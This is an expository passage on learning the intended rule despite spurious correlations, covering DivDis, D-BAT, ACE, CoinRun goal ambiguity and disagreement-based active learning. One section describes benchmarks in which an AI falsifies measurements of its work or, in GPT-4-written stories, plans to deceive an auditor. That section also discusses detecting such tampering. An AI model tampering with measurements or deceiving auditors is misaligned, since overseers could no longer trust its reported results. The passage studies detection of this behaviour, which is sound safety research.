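The reason to train several models is that one of them may learn the intended rule. In December 2023, Benoit and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne (EPFL), retested DivDis and D-BAT to find out when this works. They focused on the diversify step, because a person can only choose a rule that some model has learned. They assumed that the person would always choose the best model, and reported that model's accuracy. Their accuracies are therefore roughly the highest a person could achieve by choosing among the models.

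### Counting the rules

Suppose engineers have *n* new images, each with two possible labels. A network flexible enough to memorise arbitrary labels can label these images in 2^*n* ways without changing its answers on the training data. For 100 images, this gives about 10^30 rules. For the 600,030 unlabelled tissue images in the largest test of DivDis, the number of rules has about 180,000 digits.

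Engineers can't train that many models, so they train a few and make them differ. Benoit and colleagues proved that making models differ doesn't guarantee that any of them will be accurate on new inputs. Their Proposition 2 states that, for *N* new inputs with two possible labels, there is a set of 2*N* − 1 rules in which any two rules agree on at most half of the inputs and no rule labels more than half of them correctly.

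The smallest example has two inputs, whose true labels are 0 and 0:

| Rule | First input | Second input | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 of 2 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 of 2 |

A and B agree on neither input, A and C agree only on the second, and B and C agree only on the first. The table contains every possible labelling except the correct one. The three rules are as diverse as the proposition requires, but none of them does better than guessing.

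For more inputs, the proof uses a Hadamard code, a list of 2*N* strings of *N* binary digits in which any two strings differ in at least half of their positions. Such codes exist whenever *N* is a power of two, and for some other sizes. Flipping the positions where one string differs from the true labels makes that string match them. Flipping the same positions in every other string keeps the number of differences between any two strings the same, so each of the other 2*N* − 1 strings differs from the true labels in at least half of its positions. With 1,024 images, engineers could have 2,047 diverse models, none of which does better than chance.

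The proposition shows only that such a set exists, and training might never produce one. But it means that diversity alone can't guarantee a useful model. If two or three models are enough in practice, this must be because networks learn some rules, including the intended one, much more readily than others.

For some simpler kinds of model, a computer can list every rule that fits. Researchers call the collection of all near-best models the Rashomon set, and *Allocation Multiplicity* (2025) mentions algorithms that list it for decision trees, sparse additive models and sparse scoring systems. *Unique Rashomon Sets for Robust Active Learning* (2025) lists the near-best decision trees and uses their disagreements to decide which examples need labels. Listing the whole set is generally intractable for neural networks, so *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*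 (2026) uses the term "empirical Rashomon set" for the near-best networks that a particular training procedure can reach.

It is difficult even to find one model that fits the training data and disagrees as much as possible with a given model. Marchant and colleagues' new loss for this search found more disagreement than existing losses in almost 80% of their tests.

### The disagreement rate that suits each method

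DivDis and D-BAT also differ in which pairs of rules they favour. D-BAT's loss is zero only if the two models confidently give different labels to every unlabelled image, so the correct pair, the intended and rival concepts, can reach zero loss only if they disagree on 100% of the target data. DivDis penalises statistical dependence, so the correct pair avoids a penalty only if knowing one concept's label doesn't help predict the other's. When each label is equally common, this means the concepts disagree on 50% of the data. Daniels and colleagues later proved that the correct pair minimises each method's loss only at these rates.

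The best rate for DivDis changes when the labels are unbalanced. If one concept applies to a share *a* of the images and the other to a share *b*, independent concepts disagree at a rate of

*a*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *a*)*b*

In one version of CelebA-CC by Daniels and colleagues, 92% of the people have dark hair and 20% are men. The formula gives 0.92 · 0.80 + 0.08 · 0.20, or about 75%.

To see what happens at a low rate, take 100 target photographs: 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. The animal rule and the background rule disagree on 10 of them. Both rules answer "cow" for a share of 0.45 and "camel" for another 0.45, and each of the two mixed pairs of labels has a share of 0.05. If the rules were independent, all four shares would be 0.25. The mutual information is therefore

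2 · 0.45 · log(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 · 0.05 · log(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37 nats

This penalty is more than half of the 0.69 nats that DivDis would give two identical heads. The heads would have to disagree on 50 photographs instead of 10 to reduce the penalty to zero. At least one head would then be wrong about each of 40 ordinary photographs, such as those of cows on grass.

The table gives the penalty on the correct pair of rules at several disagreement rates. The D-BAT column assumes that both rules assign 99% probability to every label they predict. At 100%, a single agreement would make D-BAT's penalty infinite. The two columns are on different scales, so only the changes within each column matter.

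| Disagreement rate | DivDis penalty | D-BAT penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.37 | 3.53 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 2.95 |
| 50% | 0 | 1.97 |
| 75% | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0.69 | 0.02 |

Benoit and colleagues used the dataset of points on a plane to work out which rules the methods learn instead. The training points fill only two opposite quarters of a square. The intended rule separates left from right, and the rival rule separates top from bottom. Each model's boundary must be a straight line through the centre, and the first model has already learned the rival rule. To compare the losses fairly, they used a version of DivDis that trains its hypotheses one after the other, as D-BAT does.

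When the unlabelled points come only from the two quarters where the rules disagree, D-BAT's second model learns the intended rule. DivDis instead learns a diagonal line, because it disagrees with the first model on exactly half of the unlabelled points. The diagonal fits all the training data but mislabels a quarter of the points on the whole square.

When the unlabelled points come equally from all four quarters, DivDis learns the intended rule, but D-BAT learns the exact opposite of the rival rule and so gets every training point wrong. This is because the theory assumes that the models are completely certain, which makes the penalty for agreeing infinite, so it outweighs any number of training errors. The researchers saw the same result with ordinary, less certain classifiers when the weight on disagreement was large enough.

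The researchers then varied the disagreement rate on images that pair a digit with a vehicle. D-BAT again did best at 100% and DivDis at 50%. At other rates, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and tuning the weight on disagreement did not make up the loss. At rates close to zero, both methods did no better than chance.

The effect was much smaller on CelebA-CC, with gender as the cue for hair colour. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a disagreement rate of 100% and 82.8% at 50%. The sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. The order fits the theory, but the differences are under two points, so the 30-point losses may be specific to datasets in which the misleading cue is far easier to learn. Daniels and colleagues found the same best rates when they averaged over six datasets. (Their own method, ACE, needs only a lower limit on the rate.)

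Engineers need to know the disagreement rate to pick the right method, but they can't measure it directly without the intended labels. Benoit and colleagues suggest estimating the rate and mixing the two losses accordingly, or collecting unlabelled data with a suitable rate, but they didn't test either suggestion.

### The choice of network

The network also affects which rules the methods find. Benoit and colleagues tried ten combinations of architecture and pretraining (earlier training on a large general collection of images). The table gives worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds-CC for six of them. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which detects local patterns across an image. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and relates them to one another.

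| Network | Pretraining on ImageNet | Standard training | D-BAT, second model | DivDis, best head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | With labels | 30.1% | 67.7% | 70.5% |
| ViT-B/16 | With labels | 33.1% | 57.2% | 22.7% |
| ViT-B/16 | Filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 11.9% | 55.5% | 38.9% |
| ResNet-50 | Matching altered copies of an image (MoCo-v2) | 35.6% | 36.1% | 49.4% |
| ResNet-50 | None | 8.6% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
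| ViT-B/16 | None | 13.5% | 8.6% | 7.8% |

D-BAT scored about 10 points lower with the second-best network than with the best, and DivDis scored about 21 points lower. In the first two rows, the two networks were about equally poor at recognising birds against unusual backgrounds after standard training. DivDis raised the ResNet's accuracy by 40 points but lowered the transformer's by 10.

(The 70.5% is lower than the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for DivDis. Benoit and colleagues used a different version of the Waterbirds images and turned off DivDis's usual practice of randomly altering images during training, so that the comparison with D-BAT would be fair.)

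On Office-Home, which has 65 kinds of object, the transformer pretrained with labels was best for both methods, leading the second-best network by 17 points with D-BAT and 15 with DivDis. This is weaker evidence that the methods themselves are sensitive to the choice of network, because the same transformer was also far ahead with standard training. It scored 75.9% with standard training and 70.7% with DivDis.

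ImageNet accuracy did not reliably predict which network would do best either. The network with the highest ImageNet accuracy, the transformer pretrained by filling in hidden patches, did not come first with either method on either dataset. Engineers may therefore have to try many networks on each new task, and they need target labels to compare the results.

Benoit and colleagues used the agreement score to see what kind of rules the methods were finding. They labeled a set of images according to some rule, trained two networks on those labels from different random starts, and counted how often the networks agreed on other images. A high score means that this kind of network learns the rule easily. A rule that labels new images at random gets a low score because the two networks have no common pattern to learn.

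They applied this to a task that divides the ten CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. The intended rule had an agreement score of 0.83, and random labellings scored 0.63. The rules that D-BAT and DivDis found scored 0.82 and 0.81, so the network could learn them about as easily as the intended rule. But they were only 60.1% and 57.3% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. The methods had found regular patterns that fitted the training data but were mostly unrelated to the intended groups.

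Pretraining can bring the rules a network learns easily closer to human concepts. In a similar test on Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 28.9% with an untrained ResNet-50 and 81.3% with one pretrained on labelled ImageNet photographs. The agreement scores were high in both cases (0.91 and 0.86), but with pretraining the easily learned rules included one that recognised birds. These networks are small and old by the standards of 2026, so their accuracies are weak evidence of how often a current model would find the intended rule.

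### Reversing the ranking of two networks

The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues showed this using D-BAT with two architectures, a ResNet18 (a smaller convolutional network) and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which has no special structure for processing images.

The intended rule again divided the CIFAR-10 categories into two groups of five. The researchers used an earlier search method to find two rival rules, one that the MLP learns more easily than the intended rule and one that the ResNet learns more easily. They included only training images that all three rules gave the same label. The first model of each architecture therefore tends to learn that architecture's rival rule.

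The training data stayed the same throughout, and only the unlabelled images changed. In one version, the MLP's rival rule was wrong about every unlabelled image and the ResNet's was wrong about half. In the other version, these were reversed. The table gives accuracies on new images like the unlabelled ones:

| Unlabelled images | MLP | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| MLP's rival rule always wrong, ResNet's wrong half the time | 89.2% | 56.7% |
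| ResNet's rival rule always wrong, MLP's wrong half the time | 55.4% | 77.0% |

D-BAT's loss explains the reversal. When there are only two labels, a second model that always disagrees with the first is right about exactly the images the first gets wrong. It is therefore right about every unlabelled image if the first model is wrong about all of them, but about only half if the first model is wrong about half. Engineers who had tested the two networks on one set of unlabelled images would have chosen the worse network for the other set.

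The researchers repeated the experiment with a vision transformer in place of the MLP. The ranking again reversed between the two versions, but less sharply. The transformer scored 76.4% and the ResNet 58.1% in one version, while the transformer scored 68.1% and the ResNet 79.0% in the other.

Benoit and colleagues compare this case to an adversarial attack, because they used knowledge of each network to design data that would defeat it. They tested only D-BAT, though they expect DivDis to behave similarly. The experiment shows that a reversal can happen, but not how often one happens with data that wasn't designed to cause it.

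### Training more than two hypotheses

An obvious response is to train more models, so that at least one is likely to be right. Benoit and colleagues tested this with the second-best network for each method and dataset, to see whether extra hypotheses could close the gap with the best network. The table shows the accuracy of the best hypothesis found so far:

| Dataset and method | 2 hypotheses | 3 | 4 | 5 |
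|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds-CC, D-BAT | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% | 57.1% |
| Waterbirds-CC, DivDis | 49.4% | 51.7% | 49.6% | 48.4% |
| Office-Home, D-BAT | 61.9% | 62.6% | 62.6% | 62.6% |
| Office-Home, DivDis | 55.9% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 53.1% |

Adding more models or heads brought no meaningful gain. D-BAT's best score can't fall, because it keeps the earlier models when it trains a new one, but on Waterbirds-CC its third, fourth and fifth models each scored only about 45%. DivDis trains all its heads together, so adding heads can make the best one worse. Its accuracy on Waterbirds-CC fell further as the number of heads increased towards 64.

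Part of this decline may come from a fixable fault in the objective. DivDis averages its penalty over all pairs of heads, and 64 heads form 2,016 pairs. A preliminary investigation suggested that with more than about eight heads, training no longer reduces this average well. Benoit and colleagues suggest penalising the worst pair instead. Extra heads did help in Lee and colleagues' test with collages of four images. The two results are compatible, because more heads can separate more features only if the network can learn those features.

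In practice, therefore, neural networks cannot learn all the rules that fit the training data. DivDis and D-BAT learn a few of the rules that are easy for a particular network to learn, and the unlabelled data affect which ones. A person can then choose only among those. For example, with the vision transformer pretrained on labelled photographs, DivDis's better head classified only 22.7% of the worst group in Waterbirds-CC correctly, so even a person who labelled every target image would have no good head to select.

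### Theory on when a misleading cue can be removed

We can't tell from the EPFL experiments whether a better algorithm would find the intended rule. Zhou and colleagues studied this question theoretically, for a learner with labelled data from several environments. One obstacle is a lack of variety between environments, which no amount of data can make up for. They also found a second obstacle, which can remain even when the data are enough to identify the intended rule.

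Zhou and colleagues constructed cases in which the stable features are the unique best answer, and a search through every candidate set would find them from a reasonable number of examples. But the number of candidate sets grows exponentially with the number of features. With 20 features, of which 4 are stable, there are 4,845 sets of four to check, and with 200 features, of which 40 are stable, there are more than 10^42 sets of forty. They proved that any fast algorithm for these cases would also solve another search problem, which they assume no fast algorithm can solve. In their simulations, the best fast method needed up to 27 times as many examples as exhaustive search.

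The proof covers specially constructed worst cases and depends on that assumption. Zhou and colleagues also describe conditions under which fast methods succeed, for instance when the misleading features vary clearly between environments and the stable ones don't. In a simplified model, the number of examples needed from each environment is proportional to

*k*(*d* − *k*) / (*E* · γ²)

where *d* is the number of dimensions in the data, *k* is the number of stable dimensions, *E* is the number of environments, and γ measures how much the misleading cue's behaviour differs between them. Halving γ quadruples the number of examples needed, while halving the number of environments only doubles it. A few very different hospitals can therefore be more useful than many similar ones.

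These theorems don't apply directly to DivDis and D-BAT, because both methods use a single labelled source and some unlabelled data, but the distinction between the two obstacles still applies. A person's answers can supply information missing from the training data, but they don't help to find a rule that was missed in training.

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives a more hopeful result for fine-tuning, in which engineers train an existing model further on a new task. It proves that, under certain assumptions, the changes in the model's weights are enough to identify a misleading feature without extra labels. The estimate has two sources of error. One disappears as the number of training examples grows, while the other remains but is smaller when the task is complex and the correlation is surprising.

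The guarantee no longer applies if the correlation is natural. The correlation between cows and grass is probably natural in this sense, since cows spend much of their time on grass. The paper's advice is to compute the main directions in which the weights changed, inspect them, and use knowledge of the subject to judge whether any corresponds to a misleading cue worth removing.

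## ACE: making the heads disagree only where they already differ most

DivDis and D-BAT each favour the correct pair of rules only when the intended and rival concepts disagree on a particular share of the target data. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which Daniels and colleagues published in September 2025, only requires engineers to set a lower bound on the share they expect. It then trains two heads to disagree on at least that share, and the heads can agree on the rest.

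Aligned AI and the US National Institute on Aging both helped fund the work. Armstrong and Gorman, who founded Aligned AI, are among the paper's authors. Kahn (2023) reported in *A one-year-old U.K. startup says it’s achieved a major breakthrough* that a patent for ACE was pending. Some of the people who compared ACE with other methods therefore had a commercial interest in the result.

### How ACE processes a batch

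When the labels are "cow" and "camel", two heads can disagree about a photograph in two ways. The first head can predict "cow" and the second "camel", or the reverse. For each photograph, ACE multiplies the heads' probabilities to get the chance of each disagreement. It then picks the few photographs in the batch with the highest chance of each disagreement and trains the heads as if the disagreeing labels were correct.

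In the image experiments, each batch contained 64 unlabelled images. If the lower bound is 0.1 and engineers split it equally between the two patterns, each pattern gets 0.05 · 64 = 3.2 images, which ACE rounds down to three. The table shows some photographs that might appear in such a batch early in training:

| Photograph | First head's probability of "cow" | Second head's probability of "cow" | Chance of "cow, camel" | Chance of "camel, cow" |
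|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on sand, no. 1 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Cow on sand, no. 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Cow on sand, no. 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Cow on sand, no. 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Camel on grass | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.42 |
| Cow on grass | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

If no other photograph ranks higher, ACE selects the first three cows on sand for the pattern "cow, camel". It trains the first head to call them cows and the second to call them camels. The camel on grass and two other photographs would get the opposite labels. The remaining 58 photographs have no effect on this part of the training, so nothing pushes the heads to disagree about the cow on grass.

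After the weights change, the heads will probably also differ more about the fourth cow on sand, because it resembles the other three. ACE ranks the photographs again in every batch, so small early differences between the heads can grow into different rules.

This is a form of self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions as if they were labels. Self-training works best when the data form clusters and everything in a cluster has the same label. It can reinforce a model's mistakes, so ACE introduces the disagreeing labels gradually. The lower bound starts at zero and rises by the same amount after each pass through the data until it reaches the value the engineers chose.

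### The loss for two heads

ACE adjusts the weights to reduce this total:

Fit(*f*₁) + Fit(*f*₂) + λ · *S*

As in DivDis, Fit is a head's error on the training data, and engineers choose the weight λ. In the simplified form that Daniels and colleagues use in their proof, the selective disagreement loss *S* is

*S* = (1/*N*) · { Σ_*A* −[log *p*₁(cow) + log *p*₂(camel)] + Σ_*B* −[log *p*₁(camel) + log *p*₂(cow)] }

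Here *N* is the number of target photographs, *A* is the set selected for "cow, camel", *B* is the set selected for "camel, cow", and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the probabilities that the two heads give to a label.

For the first cow on sand in the table, the loss is −(log 0.7 + log 0.6), or about 0.87. It falls to 0.02 if both heads become 99% certain of the labels ACE gave them. The loss therefore gets close to zero only when both heads are confident and disagree.

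Splitting the lower bound equally doesn't suit unbalanced data. In the version of CelebA-CC where gender and hair colour disagree on half of the images, only 1% of the images show blond men. About half of random batches of 64 would contain none, so ACE would have to select other people in their place. For datasets like this, Daniels and colleagues used one lower bound for both patterns together. With a bound of 0.5, ACE needs 32 disagreements in a batch, in any mixture of the two patterns.

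The choice between separate bounds and a combined bound had a large effect on accuracy. Separate bounds worked better on balanced datasets, and a combined bound worked better on unbalanced ones. Engineers therefore need some idea of how the disagreements divide, as well as how common they are.

More heads would require more of these choices. With two labels, three heads can disagree in six patterns and five heads in 30. Daniels and colleagues used two heads in all their experiments, and their proof covers only that case.

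### When the correct pair of rules has the lowest loss

Daniels and colleagues analyse the three methods using the idea of a proper scoring rule. Here, a loss is proper if no other pair of rules has a lower loss than the correct pair, the intended concept and the rival concept. They prove that ACE's loss is proper if and only if the assumed lower bound for each pattern is no higher than that pattern's true share of the target data.

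Suppose again that the 100 target photographs are 45 cows on grass, 45 camels on sand, 5 cows on sand and 5 camels on grass. A bound of 0.1, split equally between the two patterns, requires five photographs for each. If one head has learned the animal and the other the background, and both are certain, the top five for "cow, camel" are the cows on sand, and the top five for "camel, cow" are the camels on grass. Both heads already give all ten photographs the required labels, so *S* is zero, its lowest possible value.

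A bound of 0.5 requires 25 photographs for each pattern, but only five fit each one. ACE would have to fill the other 40 places with ordinary photographs on which the correct rules agree. If both heads were 99% certain, each of these photographs would add about 4.6 to the sum. The heads could then reduce the loss by moving away from the correct rules.

A bound that is too low causes no such penalty, so engineers who don't know the true rate can guess low. The proof applies to ranking all the target data at once, however, while training ranks one batch at a time. If 5% of the photographs fit each pattern, about 37% of random batches of 64 contain fewer than three photographs that fit a given pattern. If 12.5% fit each pattern, this happens in only about 1% of batches. Setting the bound somewhat below the true rate is therefore safer.

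#### Why a proper loss can still lead to the wrong rules

With a proper loss, many other pairs can have the same lowest loss as the correct pair. For example, the standard training loss is also proper here, because the animal and background rules both have zero error on the training data. But two copies of the background rule have zero error too, so minimising the loss doesn't require either head to learn about animals.

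ACE rules out two identical heads, but not every wrong pair. Suppose a batch contains eight cows on sand, eight camels on grass and 48 ordinary photographs, and the bound requires exactly eight photographs for each pattern. There are 12,870 ways to divide the 16 unusual photographs between the patterns. Only two of these divisions separate animal from background, one for each way of assigning the two concepts to the heads. The loss is just as low for any other division that the network can produce confidently while still fitting the training data.

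A lower bound leaves even more possibilities. If ACE requires at least three photographs of each pattern, the heads can also agree about some cows on sand. Daniels and colleagues note that heads may learn to disagree using unrelated features as long as they perform well on the training data, so disagreement alone is not always enough to find the intended concept.

If the correct pair alone had the lowest loss, a complete search would find it, but stochastic gradient descent could still settle on another pair. Daniels and colleagues expect proper losses to work better in practice, but the proof doesn't show that they will.

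They suggest borrowing methods from domain adaptation, which trains models to work on unlabelled data from a new setting. One such method penalises a network for representing the training data and the new data differently. This could discourage a head from disagreeing because of, say, the lighting at a new nature reserve.

### Choosing the lower bound and other settings

Engineers can set the bound from knowledge of the subject, but they may not know how often the concepts disagree. Daniels and colleagues propose training ACE repeatedly with different bounds and measuring its loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same while the bound is below the true rate of disagreement, and rise once the bound is too high, because ACE then has to force disagreement about ordinary examples. Engineers would choose the highest bound before the loss rises.

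This worked very well on images that paired digits with clothing or vehicles, and moderately well on Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC. But it is hard to decide how large a rise should count. Daniels and colleagues chose their threshold after seeing the true disagreement rates and the test accuracies, so they have not shown that engineers without this information would choose a good one. The procedure also requires many training runs.

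They suggest that a future version could estimate the rate during training, perhaps by detecting unfamiliar inputs. That version would need to distinguish a cow on sand from a cow on grass photographed with a new camera. Both may look unfamiliar, but the animal and background rules disagree only about the cow on sand.

ACE does better on the related problem of choosing λ and when to stop training. Daniels and colleagues added the error on held-out training data to the disagreement loss on held-out target data, a total that requires no target labels. This total correlated almost perfectly with test performance for ACE, but for DivDis and D-BAT the correlation depended on the disagreement rate. The error on held-out training data alone was misleading for ACE, because versions with a lower error tended to do worse on the test.

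### Tests at five disagreement rates

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and standard training on six datasets with complete correlations: the points on a plane, the two kinds of paired images, Waterbirds-CC, CelebA-CC and the two-label version of MultiNLI-CC. They ran each method three times at each of five disagreement rates, from 10% to 100%. (The 10% rate corresponds to what Benoit and colleagues call a spurious ratio of 0.9.) The main measure was average accuracy on the intended and rival concepts, compared with standard training.

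The experiments tested two versions of ACE, ACE 0.1 and ACE 0.5, named for their lower bounds on the rate. Across the six datasets, ACE outperformed the earlier methods when the bound was no higher than the true rate and fairly close to it. DivDis and D-BAT were again sensitive to the rate, as expected from their losses.

ACE 0.5 was more robust than the theory suggests. On the three more realistic datasets, its worst-group accuracy roughly matched or beat every other method's at nearly all disagreement rates, including some below its assumed bound. Raising the bound gradually seems to be part of the reason. Without this schedule, ACE 0.5 did substantially worse at low rates, while ACE 0.1 did only slightly worse.

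The comparison may have put D-BAT at a disadvantage, because Daniels and colleagues tuned the weight on disagreement using each dataset's default rate, usually close to 50%, then used the same weight at the other rates. This suits DivDis and ACE 0.5 better than D-BAT, whose loss assumes complete disagreement. Daniels and colleagues say the best weight for D-BAT probably depends on the rate, but they had no good way to choose it without target labels.

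On Waterbirds-CC and CelebA-CC, DivDis was more accurate on the intended concept than on the rival one, even though standard training favored the rival. This is odd, because a method meant to recover both rules would ideally learn the easier one at least as well.

#### The ordinary Waterbirds dataset

ACE assumes that the concepts fit the training data equally well, so it could plausibly do badly when one fits better. Daniels and colleagues tested this on the ordinary version of Waterbirds, in which the correlation is incomplete.

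The table gives their results, with the variation between runs for worst-group accuracy:

| Method | Background, average accuracy | Bird, worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ACE 0.5 | 90.7% | 70.9% ± 2.3 |
| DivDis | 72.9% | 67.7% ± 8.1 |
| ACE 0.1 | 74.0% | 53.9% ± 12.8 |
| Standard training | 63.1% | 51.1% ± 10.2 |
| D-BAT | 68.7% | 33.1% ± 23.4 |

ACE 0.5 and DivDis recognised birds about equally well. The 3.2-point difference between them is smaller than the variation between DivDis's runs. ACE 0.5 was much better at recognising the background, and it is the only method in the table that clearly learned both concepts, even though both heads received bird labels during training.

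ACE 0.1 hardly improved on standard training in the worst group. In the dataset's usual mix of target images, bird and background disagree about half the time, so a bound of 0.5 is almost exactly right and a bound of 0.1 is far too low. Setting the bound cautiously low keeps the loss proper, but it can reduce accuracy a lot.

Daniels and colleagues also tried giving background labels to one head. This raised ACE 0.5's worst-group accuracy to 75.6% and D-BAT's to 50.3%, but barely changed the result for ACE 0.1 or DivDis. Engineers can use this version only if they already know the rival concept and have labels for it.

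These figures can be compared with one another, but not with results from other papers. Lee and colleagues reported a worst-group accuracy above 80% for DivDis on this dataset, but Daniels and colleagues got only 67.7% when they ran it. Pagliardini and colleagues' figure for D-BAT is the average accuracy over all the test images, not worst-group accuracy.

### Learning what the goal is in CoinRun

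Aligned AI had announced a result for ACE two years earlier, in a setting closer to the original motivation for concept extrapolation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested whether ACE could help an agent playing the game *CoinRun* detect that its goal was ambiguous.

In the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right end of the training levels, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. The agent trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. In the new levels, the coin could be anywhere, and the agent received no rewards.

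The ACE agent first explored 50 of the new levels, moving mainly to the right, and recorded the first 50 steps of each. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from the original training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person then saw two images, each scoring highly on a different candidate, and chose the one that showed the correct goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on the new levels, using the corresponding function as its reward.

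Armstrong and colleagues tested four agents on 50,000 new levels. One, the "prudent" agent, received no human answer and maximised the average of the two candidate rewards.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves or jumps right at random | 55.50% |
| Standard training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both rewards | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human answer | 71.70% |

The random agent's score shows that an agent often gets the coin by accident on its way to the right. Armstrong and colleagues therefore measured improvement over that score. Standard training added 3.63 percentage points and ACE with a human answer added 16.20, more than four times as much.

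The recordings of play also suggest that the agents had different goals. In one level, both jumped over the coin. The standard agent stayed at the right-hand wall, jumping up and down, while the ACE agent went back for the coin.

The human answer added about 6 points, judging by the difference between the two ACE agents. In the paper, a person chose the candidate for the agent that scored 71.70%, although Kahn described ACE as working out for itself which candidate best explained the new data. The candidates came from a fairly small amount of exploration. Armstrong told Kahn that the company saw good progress with half as many new levels, and that it eventually wanted an agent to find the right goal the first time it met an unfamiliar situation.

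The standard agent did no further training on the new levels, so practice there could account for some of the gain, although the 100,000 steps of practice were only 0.05% of the original training. The paper calls ACE proprietary and doesn't explain how it generates the two reward functions, so other researchers can't reproduce the result from the paper. The 2025 description of ACE doesn't show whether the agent used the same algorithm. Even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels.

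### Detecting falsified measurements

Daniels and colleagues also tested ACE on language models, using a problem in which an AI can tamper with the measurements of its work, as in the carbon dioxide sensor example. In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) built datasets for testing whether a model can tell real successes from falsified ones.

Each example in the "Diamond in a Vault" dataset is a short computer program. A list called a vault starts with a diamond in it, and then a "protector" and a "robber" each perform several actions. Three measurements check whether something in the vault shines like a diamond, whether something is as hard as one, and whether the vault's printed description contains the word "Diamond". If the robber removes the diamond but the program replaces it with a hard rock and alters the other two checks, all three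 measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone.

The trusted examples use simple actions that never lead to successful tampering. The untrusted examples also include more complicated actions, and in about 10% of these examples all the measurements are positive even though the diamond is missing. The intended concept is "the diamond is in the vault", and the rival concept is "all the measurements are positive". The two concepts agree on every trusted example, so they are completely correlated in the trusted data.

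The "Generated Stories" dataset consists of stories GPT-4 wrote about an AI that has to earn a certain profit. An auditor checks the bank's website, calls the bank and examines the transactions. In some stories, the AI plans to deceive the auditor instead of earning the money. The intended concept is whether the account really contains the required profit.

In these experiments, all the measurements may be positive when the real outcome is negative, but the AI never makes a good outcome look bad. The concepts can therefore disagree in only one way, and ACE needs only one pattern of disagreement. No person has to choose between the heads either, because the intended head must be the one that answers "no" when they disagree.

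A method's score is the chance that it rates a random real success above a random falsified one, so guessing scores 0.5. Daniels and colleagues compared ACE 0.1 and DivDis with two simple baselines and the best method from the original benchmark. The benchmark method trains a probe, a small classifier applied to the language model's internal activity, to recognise examples with both positive and negative measurements. Such inconsistency can be a sign of failed tampering.

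The probe did best on both datasets, scoring 0.985 on the diamonds and 0.961 on the stories. ACE came within 0.01 of the probe on the diamonds. It was further behind on the stories, but still much better than the baselines. DivDis beat the baselines on both datasets but scored lower than ACE, especially on the stories.

Scores for this kind of probe also differ between papers. Roger and colleagues had reported 0.95 and 0.86. Daniels and colleagues suspect that the gap comes from different random starting weights and data order, but they do not rule out a more important cause.

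ACE used less information than the probe because it treated the untrusted examples as unlabelled and ignored their measurements. Daniels and colleagues suggest that this could make it useful against an AI skilled enough never to leave traces of failed tampering. The probe would then have no inconsistent measurements to learn from. This is a good reason to study ACE further, but the experiment doesn't test the idea, since both datasets contain such traces. Daniels and colleagues didn't use the original benchmark's two other datasets, which lack strong evidence of failed tampering.

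The untrusted examples are also harder than the trusted ones, whether or not anyone has tampered with the measurements. Two heads could therefore disagree about a complicated program just because neither learned to follow programs like it, even if the diamond is safe. Daniels and colleagues suggest combining ACE with domain adaptation to reduce this problem. The problem could be more serious outside the benchmark, where engineers may not know how common tampering is and can't check which disagreements are due to it.

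## Choosing the questions to put to a human and counting how many are needed

Once a method has produced several rules that fit the training data, engineers must decide which inputs a person should label to choose between them. DivDis ranks inputs by how much its heads disagree. Cohn, Atlas and Ladner had already worked out a theory of this idea and built a neural network version in *Improving Generalization with Active Learning* (1994).

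### Asking only where the surviving rules disagree

The theory starts with every rule in some class that fits the labels collected so far. On many inputs these rules all give the same label, so if one of them is correct, a person's answer would add nothing. The other inputs form the region of uncertainty, where at least two surviving rules disagree. The resulting algorithm, known as CAL after its authors' initials, goes through unlabelled inputs one at a time:

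1. If all the surviving rules give the input the same label, skip it.
2. Otherwise, ask a person for the label.
3. Discard every rule that gives a different label, then go to the next input.

*Refined Error Bounds for Several Learning Algorithms* (2015) summarises the principle as never requesting a label that the learner could already deduce. *A Compression Technique for Analyzing Disagreement-Based Active Learning* (2014) explains that the correct rule stays in the set at every step if it is there at the start and the person makes no mistakes.

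Cohn and colleagues write α for the share of inputs in the region of uncertainty. No surviving rule can have an error rate above α, and α is also the chance that a random label will eliminate at least one rule. Random labels therefore become less useful as learning shrinks α. When α is 1%, about 99 of every 100 random labels eliminate no rules, whereas every label CAL requests eliminates at least one.

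No one can list all the rules that a neural network could learn, so Cohn and colleagues trained two networks that both fitted the labelled examples. One labelled as many other inputs as possible "negative", and the other labelled as many as possible "positive". A person then labelled inputs on which the two networks disagreed. This method is close to the diversify and disambiguate steps, and it came 28 years before DivDis and D-BAT. In one test, the task was to judge whether an electrical power system was secure. Training on 500 randomly chosen inputs and 2,000 chosen by disagreement gave an error rate of 4.21%, compared with 4.82% for 2,500 randomly chosen inputs.

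That gain is modest, and Cohn and colleagues explained why larger networks might gain even less. If a network is flexible enough, some pair of rules that still fit the data will disagree about almost any input until the network has nearly learned the concept. By then, choosing the questions carefully no longer matters much.

### Learners that must never guess

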